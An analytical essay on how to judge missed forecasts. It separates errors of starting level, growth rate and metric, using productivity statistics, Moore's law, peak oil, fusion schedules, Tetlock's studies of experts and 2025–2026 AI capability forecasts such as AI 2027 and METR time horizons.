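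A last test compares national income with national output, which should be equal, though statisticians measure them from different sources. If companies pay workers to make products and then give the products away, income should exceed measured output. It did after 2004, by an average of 0.4% of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and averaged 0.6% from then until 2004. The share of income going to workers also fell after 2004, although paying them to make free products should have raised it.

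### Free services and hidden investment

Gordon thought Byrne and colleagues were too dismissive of free internet services. They cited an estimate that these services add the equivalent of 0.3 points a year to growth. Gordon calculated that Syverson's figure of $842 billion would raise this to 0.6 points, a third of the slowdown. But email, search engines and online encyclopedias arrived before 2004, and free television reached most American homes in the early 1950s. Free services can help explain a slowdown only if they added more to growth after 2004 than before.

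Counting the value of free services also changes what is being measured. Someone asking whether Americans' lives improved faster than GDP suggests should include it, but a government that has forecast its tax revenue from market output should leave it out, because it cannot tax the enjoyment of a free video.

Martin Feldstein of Harvard argued that official figures had understated productivity growth for sixty years, perhaps substantially, and that economists should reconsider the recent decline. Evidence of a long-running understatement gives little reason to doubt the decline. If the statistics missed one percentage point of growth every year, true growth fell by exactly as much as measured growth did.

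Another reply more directly meets the requirement that the bias grow. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) points out that a major new technology requires investments that national accounts measure poorly. Suppose a firm's staff spend a tenth of their time learning a new computer system and reorganising their work around it. The firm sells less per hour, and statisticians record lower productivity, though the staff are building something of lasting value. Once the new way of working takes effect, the firm sells more, and the statistics overstate productivity growth because they never counted the investment behind it. The bias therefore changes predictably over time, from understating productivity growth to overstating it.

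It is less clear that the J-curve correction helps explain the slowdown after 2004. "The Productivity J-Curve", a 2018 working paper, estimated that true total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the gap grew by about 0.3 points a year. Growth in total factor productivity slowed by roughly 1¼ points, so the correction would explain only about a quarter of the slowdown even if the gap had not grown at all in the preceding decade. If more than about three of the first 11 points arose between 1995 and 2004, the correction makes the slowdown larger. That is plausible, since firms were investing heavily in computers and software in those years. A forecaster who uses the J-curve to defend a trend must also predict that measured growth will later exceed true growth.

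The official figures can have a large bias even if the slowdown is real. Martin Baily had expected measurement error to explain a good part of the slowdown, but changed his mind after reading Byrne and colleagues' paper. He noted that the statistics still largely omit improvements in hospital care.

### British hours worked

British figures for 2025 show how better data can change estimates of recent growth without changing the longer record. According to the official statistics, output rose by 1.4% in the year to the second quarter and hours worked rose by 1.9%, so productivity fell by 0.5%.

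The hours came from the Labour Force Survey, whose sample had become small and unrepresentative, especially since the pandemic. Christensen and Thwaites, writing for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, estimated employment mainly from tax records instead. They found that the number of people in work had been falling for about a year. On their figures, productivity had risen by 1.6%.

A forecaster hoping for a recovery could mistake the difference of 2.1 points for a surge in hiring. The survey's employment rate agreed with the rate based on tax records before 2020, and by mid-2025 it was within 0.1 percentage points of that rate. In between, the survey missed some workers, who were counted again as statisticians repaired it.

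If productivity in mid-2025 is set to 100 on both measures, the figure for a year earlier is 100.5 on the official measure and 98.4 on the corrected one. The correction raises growth in the latest year by lowering its starting level. This lowers growth in the preceding years by the same total, and growth since 2019 hardly changes, so Christensen and Thwaites still recommended a lower forecast for long-run growth.

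Their argument concerns the number of people in work, and an error in the hours each person works could behave differently. The new count of hours that the Office for National Statistics adopted in September 2026 added 0.6 points a year to productivity growth for 2010–2024, which raises productivity by almost 9% relative to its starting level. The bias in the old count had therefore grown over that period. Working out how much of the slowdown since the financial crisis disappears would require comparing this change with the new method's effect on growth before the crisis.

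### Scoring forecasts when the definition changes

The Office for Budget Responsibility also changed the quantity it forecast. Until March 2022 it forecast gross value added per hour, excluding oil and gas, and from November 2022 it forecast GDP per hour. Anyone judging its record over the whole period has to decide which series to compare with each forecast.

Castle and colleagues scored each forecast against the latest figures for the measure it was meant to predict. They compared forecasts made up to March 2022 with the old measure and later ones with the new measure. They also switched the data for their own rival forecasts at the same date, so both methods always predicted the same measure.

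Suppose GDP per hour grows 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the old measure. A five-year forecast that was exactly right for the old measure would look 1% too low against the new one, so the forecaster would appear too pessimistic without having made a mistake. If the forecast was too high for the old measure, the switch would hide part of the error.

The official long-range forecasts did worse than the simple method on both measures, so the change of definition can't explain the difference. Comparing forecasts on both measures requires someone to keep producing the old series, since a five-year forecast from March 2022 runs to 2027.

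The three researchers also corrected a flaw in their 2022 study, which had treated hours worked as if statisticians never revised them. They now used the figures for hours as recorded at each date, although revisions to hours were much smaller than revisions to output.

### When a new metric is legitimate

A new metric should meet three conditions to count as better and not just more convenient. The first is that the reasons for the change should predate the miss, or at least not depend on it. A forecaster can justify a change by pointing to a known fault in a survey, but not by searching for a more favourable series after a bad result. A reason discovered after the miss can still be sound, but the other two conditions then matter more.

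The forecaster should also recalculate the starting value, the growth rate and the earlier forecasts on the new measure, including forecasts that came true. Suppose a new instrument reads 400 at month 24, matching the forecast, where the old one read 283. If the new instrument would have read 141 at month 0, the quantity still doubled only one and a half times, and the miss is unchanged. Similarly, Byrne and colleagues' correction for computer prices no longer seemed to explain the slowdown once they also applied it to the years before 2004.

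A forecaster who changes the metric should report scores on both the old and new metrics, at least for forecasts made before the change, so readers can see whether the verdict on a forecast depends on the metric. The same applies to evaluators who change the tasks they use to test AI systems.

### Moore's law and its many measures

Moore's law has survived for six decades partly because people have used the name for several different trends. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year. Putting more components on a chip reduced the packaging cost of each one, but too many made defects so common that the cost per component rose again. Moore expected the lowest-cost number to rise from about 60 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975, a factor of roughly 1,000.

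By 1975 the most complex chips had come within about a factor of two of that figure, a remarkable success for a ten-year forecast. But the most complex chip a company can make usually has more components than the one with the lowest cost per component, so the change of metric makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was.

In the same year, Moore publicly lowered his forecast growth rate. He attributed past progress to larger chips, smaller components and layouts that wasted less space. He argued that little wasted space remained, so one of these three sources of growth was running out. He expected doubling to slow to about every two years by around 1980.

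This was a good revision of the slope. Moore announced it, gave a physical reason for it, and was not using it to excuse a failed forecast. The new slope was also a risky prediction. Intel's 8086 processor had 29,000 transistors in 1978, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which is 10.5 doublings in 22 years, or one every 25 months. Yearly doubling would have produced about 120 billion transistors.

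The revision means that no single rate has held since 1965. Doubling every two years from about 60 components would have given only about 2,000 in 1975. People who say the two-year law has held from the beginning are applying the revised slope to a decade it doesn't fit.

A popular version of Moore's law gives a doubling time of 18 months. It comes from David House, an Intel executive, who was describing computer performance. Performance could grow faster than the number of transistors because the transistors themselves were becoming faster. House's figure was reasonable for performance, but applied to transistor counts it would have overstated growth between 1978 and 2000 by a factor of about 18.

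For a long time the difference between the two quantities mattered little to buyers, because both grew quickly. The textbook authors John Hennessy and David Patterson tracked the speed of single processors on standard programs:

| Period | Growth in speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% a year | 20 months |
| 2003–2011 | 23% a year | 40 months |
| 2011–2015 | 12% a year | 6 years |
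| 2015–2018 | 3.5% a year | 20 years |

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter. When that stopped being true, manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip instead of making one much faster. The number of transistors kept rising.

Anyone who had forecast speed was now wrong about the slope. Citing transistor counts doesn't make that forecast right, although it is a fair defence of Moore's own, since he had counted components from the start. Substituting speed for counts was harmless as a rule of thumb in the 1990s, but it failed as a change of metric because the two were linked only by a property of transistors that did not last.

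In 2017 Intel proposed another measure, the number of transistors per square millimetre, averaged over two common types of circuit. Manufacturers named each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, but these names had long since stopped matching any particular dimension. This problem predated Intel's delays, but the timing of the proposal was convenient for Intel because its next generation was already late. Intel said the new generation would be 2.7 times as dense as the one from 2014, so a launch in 2017 would still have meant that density had doubled about every two years.

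Intel also published densities for its earlier generations, which let outsiders check the trend. Volume production of the new chips began only in 2019, and by Intel's own measure the doubling time for that step was about three and a half years. The new metric was legitimate because it was capable of showing a miss, and in this case it showed one.

Counting transistors per package is a more doubtful way to continue Moore's law. In 2022 Intel set a goal of a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. A package can contain many chips, so a manufacturer can raise the count by adding chips, even if no chip improves. The measure is useful to engineers who build large systems, but a fair comparison with the old trend also needs the count per chip and the cost per transistor.

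The metric used for AI chips has moved furthest from the quantity Moore tracked. In 2023 Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, said that a single chip's speed at running AI models had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years, or roughly doubled every year. He attributed a factor of 16 to representing numbers with fewer digits, 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, 2 to skipping multiplications by zero, and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. The factor of 16 comes from changing what counts as an operation, so it doesn't help a scientist who needs the longer numbers, though a buyer whose model works just as well with shorter ones gets the full benefit.

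## Claiming to be wrong only about timing

A forecaster who finds no fault with the starting figure or the instrument may still say that the event will happen, only later. A delay has consequences for the level and the slope, which anyone who knows its length can work out. The forecaster is therefore conceding more than it seems, even while treating the date as a detail and leaving the theory alone.

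### What a delay implies

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date often depends on a trend crossing a threshold. In the running example, the forecaster expected the quantity to reach 400 in month 24, 800 in month 36 and 1,600 in month 48. The table shows how late it reaches each level under four explanations that all fit the reading of 283.

| Explanation | 400 mark | 800 mark | 1,600 mark |
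|---|---|---|---|
| Level error: 71 at the start | 6 months late | 6 months late | 6 months late |
| Slope error: doubling every 16 months | 8 months late | 12 months late | 16 months late |
| Slope break after month 12: doubling every 24 months since | 12 months late | 24 months late | 36 months late |
| Growth stopped in month 18 | Never | Never | Never |

If only the level was wrong, the delay is the error in doublings times the doubling time. Here that is half a doubling times 12 months, or 6 months. If the growth rate was wrong throughout, the delay is a fixed fraction of the original wait. Here that fraction is a third, because the doubling time is 16 months instead of 12.

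"Six months late" is therefore a claim about the level, and it moves every later date by six months too. A forecaster who moves the 400 mark to month 30 but keeps the 1,600 mark at month 48 expects two doublings in 18 months, which is faster growth than they forecast before the miss.

The first postponed date is a poor test of whether the forecaster was wrong only about timing. The trend reaches 400 at month 30 under the level explanation and at month 32 under the slope explanation, and this two-month gap is smaller than the scatter in the readings, which is 0.25 doublings, or about three months of growth. The gap widens to ten months at the 1,600 mark, but the forecaster has to wait until at least month 54 to observe it.

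The same percentage shortfall also means a shorter delay when growth is faster. A 6% shortfall puts an economy that grows by 2% a year about three years behind the forecast, but a quantity that doubles every year only about one month behind. The forecaster in the example can therefore describe a quantity 29% below the forecast as "only six months" late.

### Dates that keep receding

Suppose the quantity doubles every 16 months, and the forecaster re-bases once a year but still assumes a doubling every 12 months. The forecast date for the 1,600 mark moves from month 48 to month 51, then to 54, 57 and 60. In general,

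years the date recedes per year = 1 − (assumed doubling time)/(actual doubling time)

Here the predicted date moves back by a quarter of a year every year, because actual growth is three-quarters of the assumed rate. If a predicted date moves back by a full year every year, either the quantity is getting no closer to the threshold or the threshold is moving away as fast as the quantity grows.

Someone who says every year that an event is 30 years away never reaches a date on which the forecast fails, but the claim can still be testable. A forecaster who believes the event has a 1 in 30 chance of happening in any given year can honestly give an average wait of 30 years, however long people have already waited. But that belief also implies only a 13% chance that nothing happens for 60 years, so a long enough wait counts against it.

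### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this excuse among experts on world politics. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he collected their forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada, then returned to them once the outcomes were known. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue.

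Many of the experts whose forecasts had failed defended them. In a 1999 paper, Tetlock listed five defences. An expert could say that the conditions attached to the forecast were never met, that an outside shock interfered, that the predicted event almost happened, that it will still happen, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to matter. These defences protect the expert's beliefs from the failed forecast, much as the auxiliary hypotheses in Lakatos's protective belt protect the core of a research programme from refutation.

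Tetlock found that most experts who had been wrong did not seriously change their beliefs. Those who defended themselves strongly tended to keep their confidence, while those who offered few defences tended to lose some.

He also measured the experts' style of thinking. They completed a questionnaire about how much they liked clear rules and quick decisions, and wrote a short answer on whether the twentieth century had to be so violent. Those who preferred simple, settled explanations used the defences more.

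None of this proves that the defences were wrong. Tetlock warned against dismissing them all as rationalisation, because any one of them may be correct in a particular case. The samples were small, and the forecasts were about categories, such as whether a regime would survive. Trend forecasts allow a further check. Nobody can measure with much precision how close Quebec is to leaving Canada, but a forecaster who says that a quantity will reach 400 later than predicted can show whether it is still rising.

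Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes's theorem required, given the odds they had stated beforehand. According to Collins's summary in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, moved about 59% of the required distance after a surprise. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way.

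Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory and had predicted that the outcome that occurred would have a 20% chance if the theory was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. Under Bayes's theorem, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 57%. A typical fox would lower it to about 67% and a typical hedgehog to about 76%.

Some hedgehogs replied that the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. But Collins notes that the hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so at most a few of them could be right about the long run. Experts were also much more willing to excuse their own near misses than other people's.

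### Peak oil

The geologist M. King Hubbert forecast in the 1950s that American oil production would peak around 1970 and then fall as it had risen. For decades, production appeared to have peaked in 1970, as he had forecast. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*, output that year was nearly 20% higher than Hubbert had forecast, and by 2000 it was 2.3 times his figure. Hubbert made his reputation by getting the date right, even though his production forecasts were too low.

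For the world as a whole, Hubbert expected a peak in 1990 or 2000. Later geologists, including Colin Campbell and Kenneth Deffeyes, moved it back:

| Forecaster | Date of the world peak |
|---|---|
| Hubbert | 1990 or 2000 |
| Campbell, Deffeyes and others | 2000 or 2003 |
| Deffeyes | 24 November 2005 |
| Campbell, as reported in 2004 | Decline after 2008 |
| Campbell's model, as reported in 2006 | 2010, with wide uncertainty |

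The 2004 date comes from *Reflection on Colin Campbell's 1999 predictions* (smiley, 2004), a comparison by a peak-oil forum member, and the 2006 date comes from Resilience's *Looking in the rear view mirror*. In those two years Campbell's date moved by two years. Resilience's *Dire Prophecy* reports that the oil industry had already complained that he kept postponing the peak, from 1995 to 2005. The industry was hardly neutral, but it was right that the dates had moved.

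Deffeyes took the opposite course and announced that the peak had passed. "My career as a prophet is over," he wrote. "I'm now an historian." Chapman's *The End of Peak Oil* reports that in 2010 he still maintained that the world would never exceed its 2005 output. That was a risky prediction, and it failed within a few years.

Hubbert's model may explain why the predicted dates receded. On a symmetrical curve, output peaks when producers have extracted half of the recoverable oil. If they extract about 30 billion barrels a year, 60 billion more recoverable barrels than expected would delay the halfway point by one year. Underestimating the total once therefore delays the peak once, but if new drilling methods and higher prices make another 60 billion barrels recoverable every year, the peak recedes by a year every year. The industry's objection that the theory allowed too little for technology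 amounts to saying that the geologists treated a growing total as fixed.

The peak may still come. In 2024 the International Energy Agency expected one by 2030, but mainly because electric cars would weaken demand. A peak caused by weaker demand wouldn't show that Campbell was merely early, since he had argued that supply would run short.

One advocate handled the failure of his own forecast better. In 2006 he told an Australian Senate inquiry that falling world production would be self-evident by 2010. In *Looking in the rear view mirror* he admits that it clearly wasn't, and that he had thought he was being conservative. He could tell he was wrong because he had specified what should be observed and by when.

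### Fusion power

The standard joke about receding dates is that electricity from fusion, the process that powers the sun, is always 30 years away. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reports that in 1968 the physicist David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years. He thought fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003.

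A researcher with 60 years in the field describes an even worse pattern in Physics Today. The promised wait for a reactor was always as long as the research had already lasted (a decade after the first decade, two decades after the second), so the promised date slipped by two years every year.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, checked the joke against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. They noted how far off each one said fusion was and fitted a curve. For a first plant that supplies the grid, counting back from 2022, the curve gives these values:

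| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The predicted date moved later by almost two years per calendar year in the first decade and by about one year per calendar year in the second, then stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

The evidence for that is thin. They counted quotations as forecasts, so a writer who remarked that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy was recorded as expecting it in 50 years. The data therefore consist partly of the joke they were used to test. The result also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the same data, which was not statistically significant, has the remaining time shrinking by only a quarter of a year per year, and at that rate a plant that is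 "20 years away" would take 80 years to arrive. A steady forecast date shows only that people have stopped postponing it, which they might do because of real progress or because new companies are making bold promises.

Fusion researchers have an explanation for the delay that others can check. In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (May 2026), Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion startup, says that the early optimism assumed adequate, steady funding, which never came. Analysts can measure funding separately, as they can the forcing in the climate projections that assumed too much of it. The explanation could also now be proved wrong, since private investment has grown every year recently. Romero Talamás expects a machine that produces more energy than all its equipment consumes within about ten years. If investment continues but no such machine is built in that time,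 lack of money was not the main obstacle.

### Late forecasts that came true

Forecasters who say they were wrong only about timing are sometimes right. According to Physics Today, people also used to joke that electric rocket propulsion was always 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Without the original forecast dates, though, we can't tell how late it was or whether the delay kept growing.

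The National Ignition Facility in California is a better case because it had a deadline. Its lasers compress a tiny capsule of fuel, and its scientists planned to reach ignition by 2012, meaning that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered. They fell far short, and in 2016 US government reviewers questioned whether the facility could ever reach ignition in its existing form. In 2021 one shot released about 70% of the energy the lasers delivered, and in December 2022 another released more than the lasers delivered. By May 2026 the facility had reached ignition ten times.

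In 2012, the claim that laser fusion would still reach ignition, only later than forecast, was little more than a hope. By 2021 there was good evidence for it, because the energy released had risen several hundredfold and was close to the threshold. The eventual success confirmed that ignition was possible, but the computer simulations that had predicted it by 2012 were still wrong. The success is also weak evidence about when a fusion power plant will be built, because the lasers drew roughly a hundred times more energy from the grid than the fuel released.

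A late success is also easy to remember. To know how often the excuse is right, someone would have to list postponed forecasts before learning how they ended, including the ones people have forgotten.

### What a timing claim has to include

A legitimate timing claim needs a new date, a reason for the delay, and an observation before the new date that would refute it. In the running example, the forecaster could say at month 24 that the starting value was actually 71, so the quantity will reach 1,600 in month 54. The forecaster could also predict that readings around month 48 will average above 951. Measured in doublings, 951 is midway between the 1,131 expected from a level error and the 800 expected from a slope error. With independent scatter of 0.25 doublings, a single reading would fall on the wrong side of 951 about one time in six, but the average of four would do so about 2% of the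 time.

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, comes close to meeting this standard. In 2016 its council moved the first operation to December 2025, five years later than in the previous schedule, according to FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date*. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) then set out another schedule:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
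|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power plant | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay in the first row overstates the slippage, because the 2016 plan called for a brief, low-energy test of an unfinished machine, while the new plan starts with a much more complete one. The last row compares the same milestone in both plans. Its date moved back four years over eight years, so the project advanced at half the planned speed. At that rate, the work planned for the remaining 15 years would take 30.

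ITER blames its delay on the pandemic, faulty components that needed repair, and overly optimistic planning. The first two are reasons to expect better, since the pandemic is over and the repairs are specific, but optimistic planning could easily happen again. ITER also admits it had known since October 2020 that it could not meet its 2025 target, so the project was late for almost four years without a new date.

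Progress against the new schedule can already be checked. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early, and that the last is due about a year later. This is evidence against the half-speed projection, though assembling the core is only one part of the work. A long delay to the last section would be an early warning that the 2034 date might be missed.

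Helion, an American fusion company, has been less precise. It once said its prototype would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It has since postponed the demonstration and changed the metric. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the goal had become "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which any amount of electricity would satisfy. Helion says the old term was poorly defined and caused confusion, although the rest of the industry uses it.

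The company also used to say that its first power plant would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year on its website, without defining them, and an executive has ruled out full power before 2029 or 2030. The executive's statement gives only an earliest date for full power, so no delay could prove it wrong. The firmest remaining commitment is in Helion's contract with Microsoft, which the executive said requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028.

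## How forecasters of AI progress revised their trends in 2025 and 2026

Some of the measures that AI forecasters extrapolate double several times a year, so they learn whether a missed forecast was only early sooner than oil and fusion forecasters, who can wait decades.

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. They included many figures with dates attached so that readers could check them. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since graded the scenario and revised its forecasts several times, changing the level, the slope and the metric.

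AI 2027 described faster progress than two of its co-authors, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo, expected when it was published. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late, when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was later still. Slower progress than in the scenario therefore doesn't by itself show that either forecaster was wrong.

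### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The group's forecasts relied heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that METR expects the system to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, found that the best systems' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

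As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives

80% horizon = H/4^(1/β)

If β is the same for every system, the 80% horizon is a constant fraction of the 50% horizon, so a stricter threshold lowers the trend's level without changing its slope. If β falls over time, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

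On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These levels differ by a factor of 5.5, or about two and a half doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 17 months after the 50% horizon does. Two forecasters who agree on the growth rate can therefore differ by more than a year on dates if they use different success rates.

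### Grading the 2025 predictions

In early 2026 the authors checked their predictions for the previous year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the results as a "pace of progress", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as in the scenario. For a quantity with a steady trend, this amounts to

pace = actual growth since April 2025/predicted growth over the same period

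| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall pace was about 65%. The forecasters grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, and the forecasters did not want one subject to dominate. Their method made their scenario look worse, which is some reassurance that they did not choose it for the result.

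To turn a pace into a new date, they divide the scenario's original wait by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025)/pace

At 65% of the predicted pace, an event predicted for the start of 2027 moves to late 2027, and one predicted for the end of 2027 moves to mid-2029. The delay is longer for events predicted further ahead, so this formula treats the whole miss as a slope error. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the two dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

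### A low score from a wrong starting value

A pace calculated this way is reliable only if the starting value was right. Using the earlier symbols, with a and b for the true starting level and slope and â and b̂ for the forecaster's,

measured pace = b/b̂ + (a − â)/(h·b̂)

The first term is the true ratio of growth rates. The second comes from the level error and shrinks as the horizon h increases, so it distorts early grades the most.

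This affected the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, one of the scenario's most important quantities. The scenario's forecast of it scored badly, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start.

Suppose the forecaster assumed a starting speed-up of 1.2 and expected the part above 1 to double in nine months, giving 1.4. If the true starting value was 1.1 and the speed-up reached 1.2 nine months later, the part above 1 did double on schedule. The pace is zero measured from the assumed start of 1.2, but 1 measured from the true start. The forecaster had the right growth rate, but every later value will arrive nine months after the forecast date.

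Outside evidence supports a lower starting value. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 and found that they took longer when they could use AI tools. These programmers were not working on AI research, so the trial is only indirect evidence about the speed-up inside AI companies. The forecasters also did not use the revision to raise their low score. They later said that the score reflected a real delay, even though "pace" was an awkward way to describe it.

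The SWE-bench pace also depends on the starting score. The best system reached 74.5%, short of the predicted 85%. The original calculation used a starting score of 72%, so the system gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 0.19 of the predicted pace. A reader in the same LessWrong discussion put the best score at publication at about 64%, which makes the gain 10.5 of 21 points, or 0.5 of the predicted pace.

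### Two scores for the same time horizon

The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a curve from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their published graph, which contained an error.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal had pointed out in June 2025 that the published curve did not match the model. He also criticised the model itself. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, the total time for all later doublings is

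T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. It reaches a milestone 15 doublings away in 35.7 months. If the starting horizon was really four times shorter, the milestone is 17 doublings away, and the horizon reaches it in 37.5 months. That is a delay of less than two months, compared with nine months if the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months. Better measurements of the starting level could therefore hardly change this forecast.

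Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms, including the one about the graph, and corrected the errors. He defended accelerating growth by arguing that an AI that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills for a two-month one. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't support a particular rate, such as 10% per doubling, or show that acceleration had already begun.

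Replacing the published curve was a legitimate correction, because the replacement came from a model that predated the 2025 results. Both scores were also reported. But readers of the original graph had seen a different forecast. One of them noted in August 2025 that the graph showed a horizon of four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and he was right to count this against the original forecast.

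The score of 1.04 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the results with only one of the many possible paths the model produced. That path was a central one among those that reached a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. The horizon had grown in line with that date, but the model as a whole had favoured a later one, around December 2028.

### Longer tasks and a new trend

METR was changing the metric at the same time. In January 2026 it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a new set of tasks that included more long ones and left out some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that estimated growth rose from about 3.3-fold to tenfold a year, which cuts the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months. The new tasks may not account for most of this difference, because the older figure averages growth since 2019, while the newer one covers the faster period since 2024.

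METR had a good reason to add longer tasks. When a system solves nearly every task in a test, its estimated horizon depends on extending the curve beyond the data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that even the new set was nearly too easy, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had identified the fault before the next results came in, and it kept the old series available for comparison.

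METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction cut the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, a drop equal to roughly a month's growth at the recent rate.

Larger errors in the level are possible because human completion times are uncertain, especially for tasks that few people finished. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about these times. The horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, as one would expect if the bias is fairly constant. The analysis could not rule out one bias that varies with task difficulty. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short, and the measured growth rate is wrong too.

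The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated growth while systems were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't explain the fast growth since, because the scale is close to regular above 30 minutes.

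METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems could by then complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

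In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, explains that she had started from a 50% horizon of about five hours and assumed slightly less than two doublings a year. She raised the result a little, forecasting 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within two and a half months. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the year.

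If that was a single jump and growth then returned to a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have been about 29 hours nine months later. If it doubled every 3.6 months instead, the horizon would have been about 68 hours. A 40-hour work week lies between the two, and the measurements are too rough to tell from this one figure how much of Cotra's miss came from the level and how much from the slope.

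The new figure looks worse for AI 2027. The curve on which the horizon had scored 1.04 reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. If the reported work week is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, the best systems have an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, nearly four doublings short of 120. But on an accelerating curve, even a modest delay produces a large gap.

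Company data suggest an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' own work, and those from AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long. Part of the gap comes from measuring different things, because real projects are messier than METR's tasks. If the ratio stayed at 33, every milestone would come about 18 months later at the recent growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is also growing, which would make it a slope error, but his evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October.

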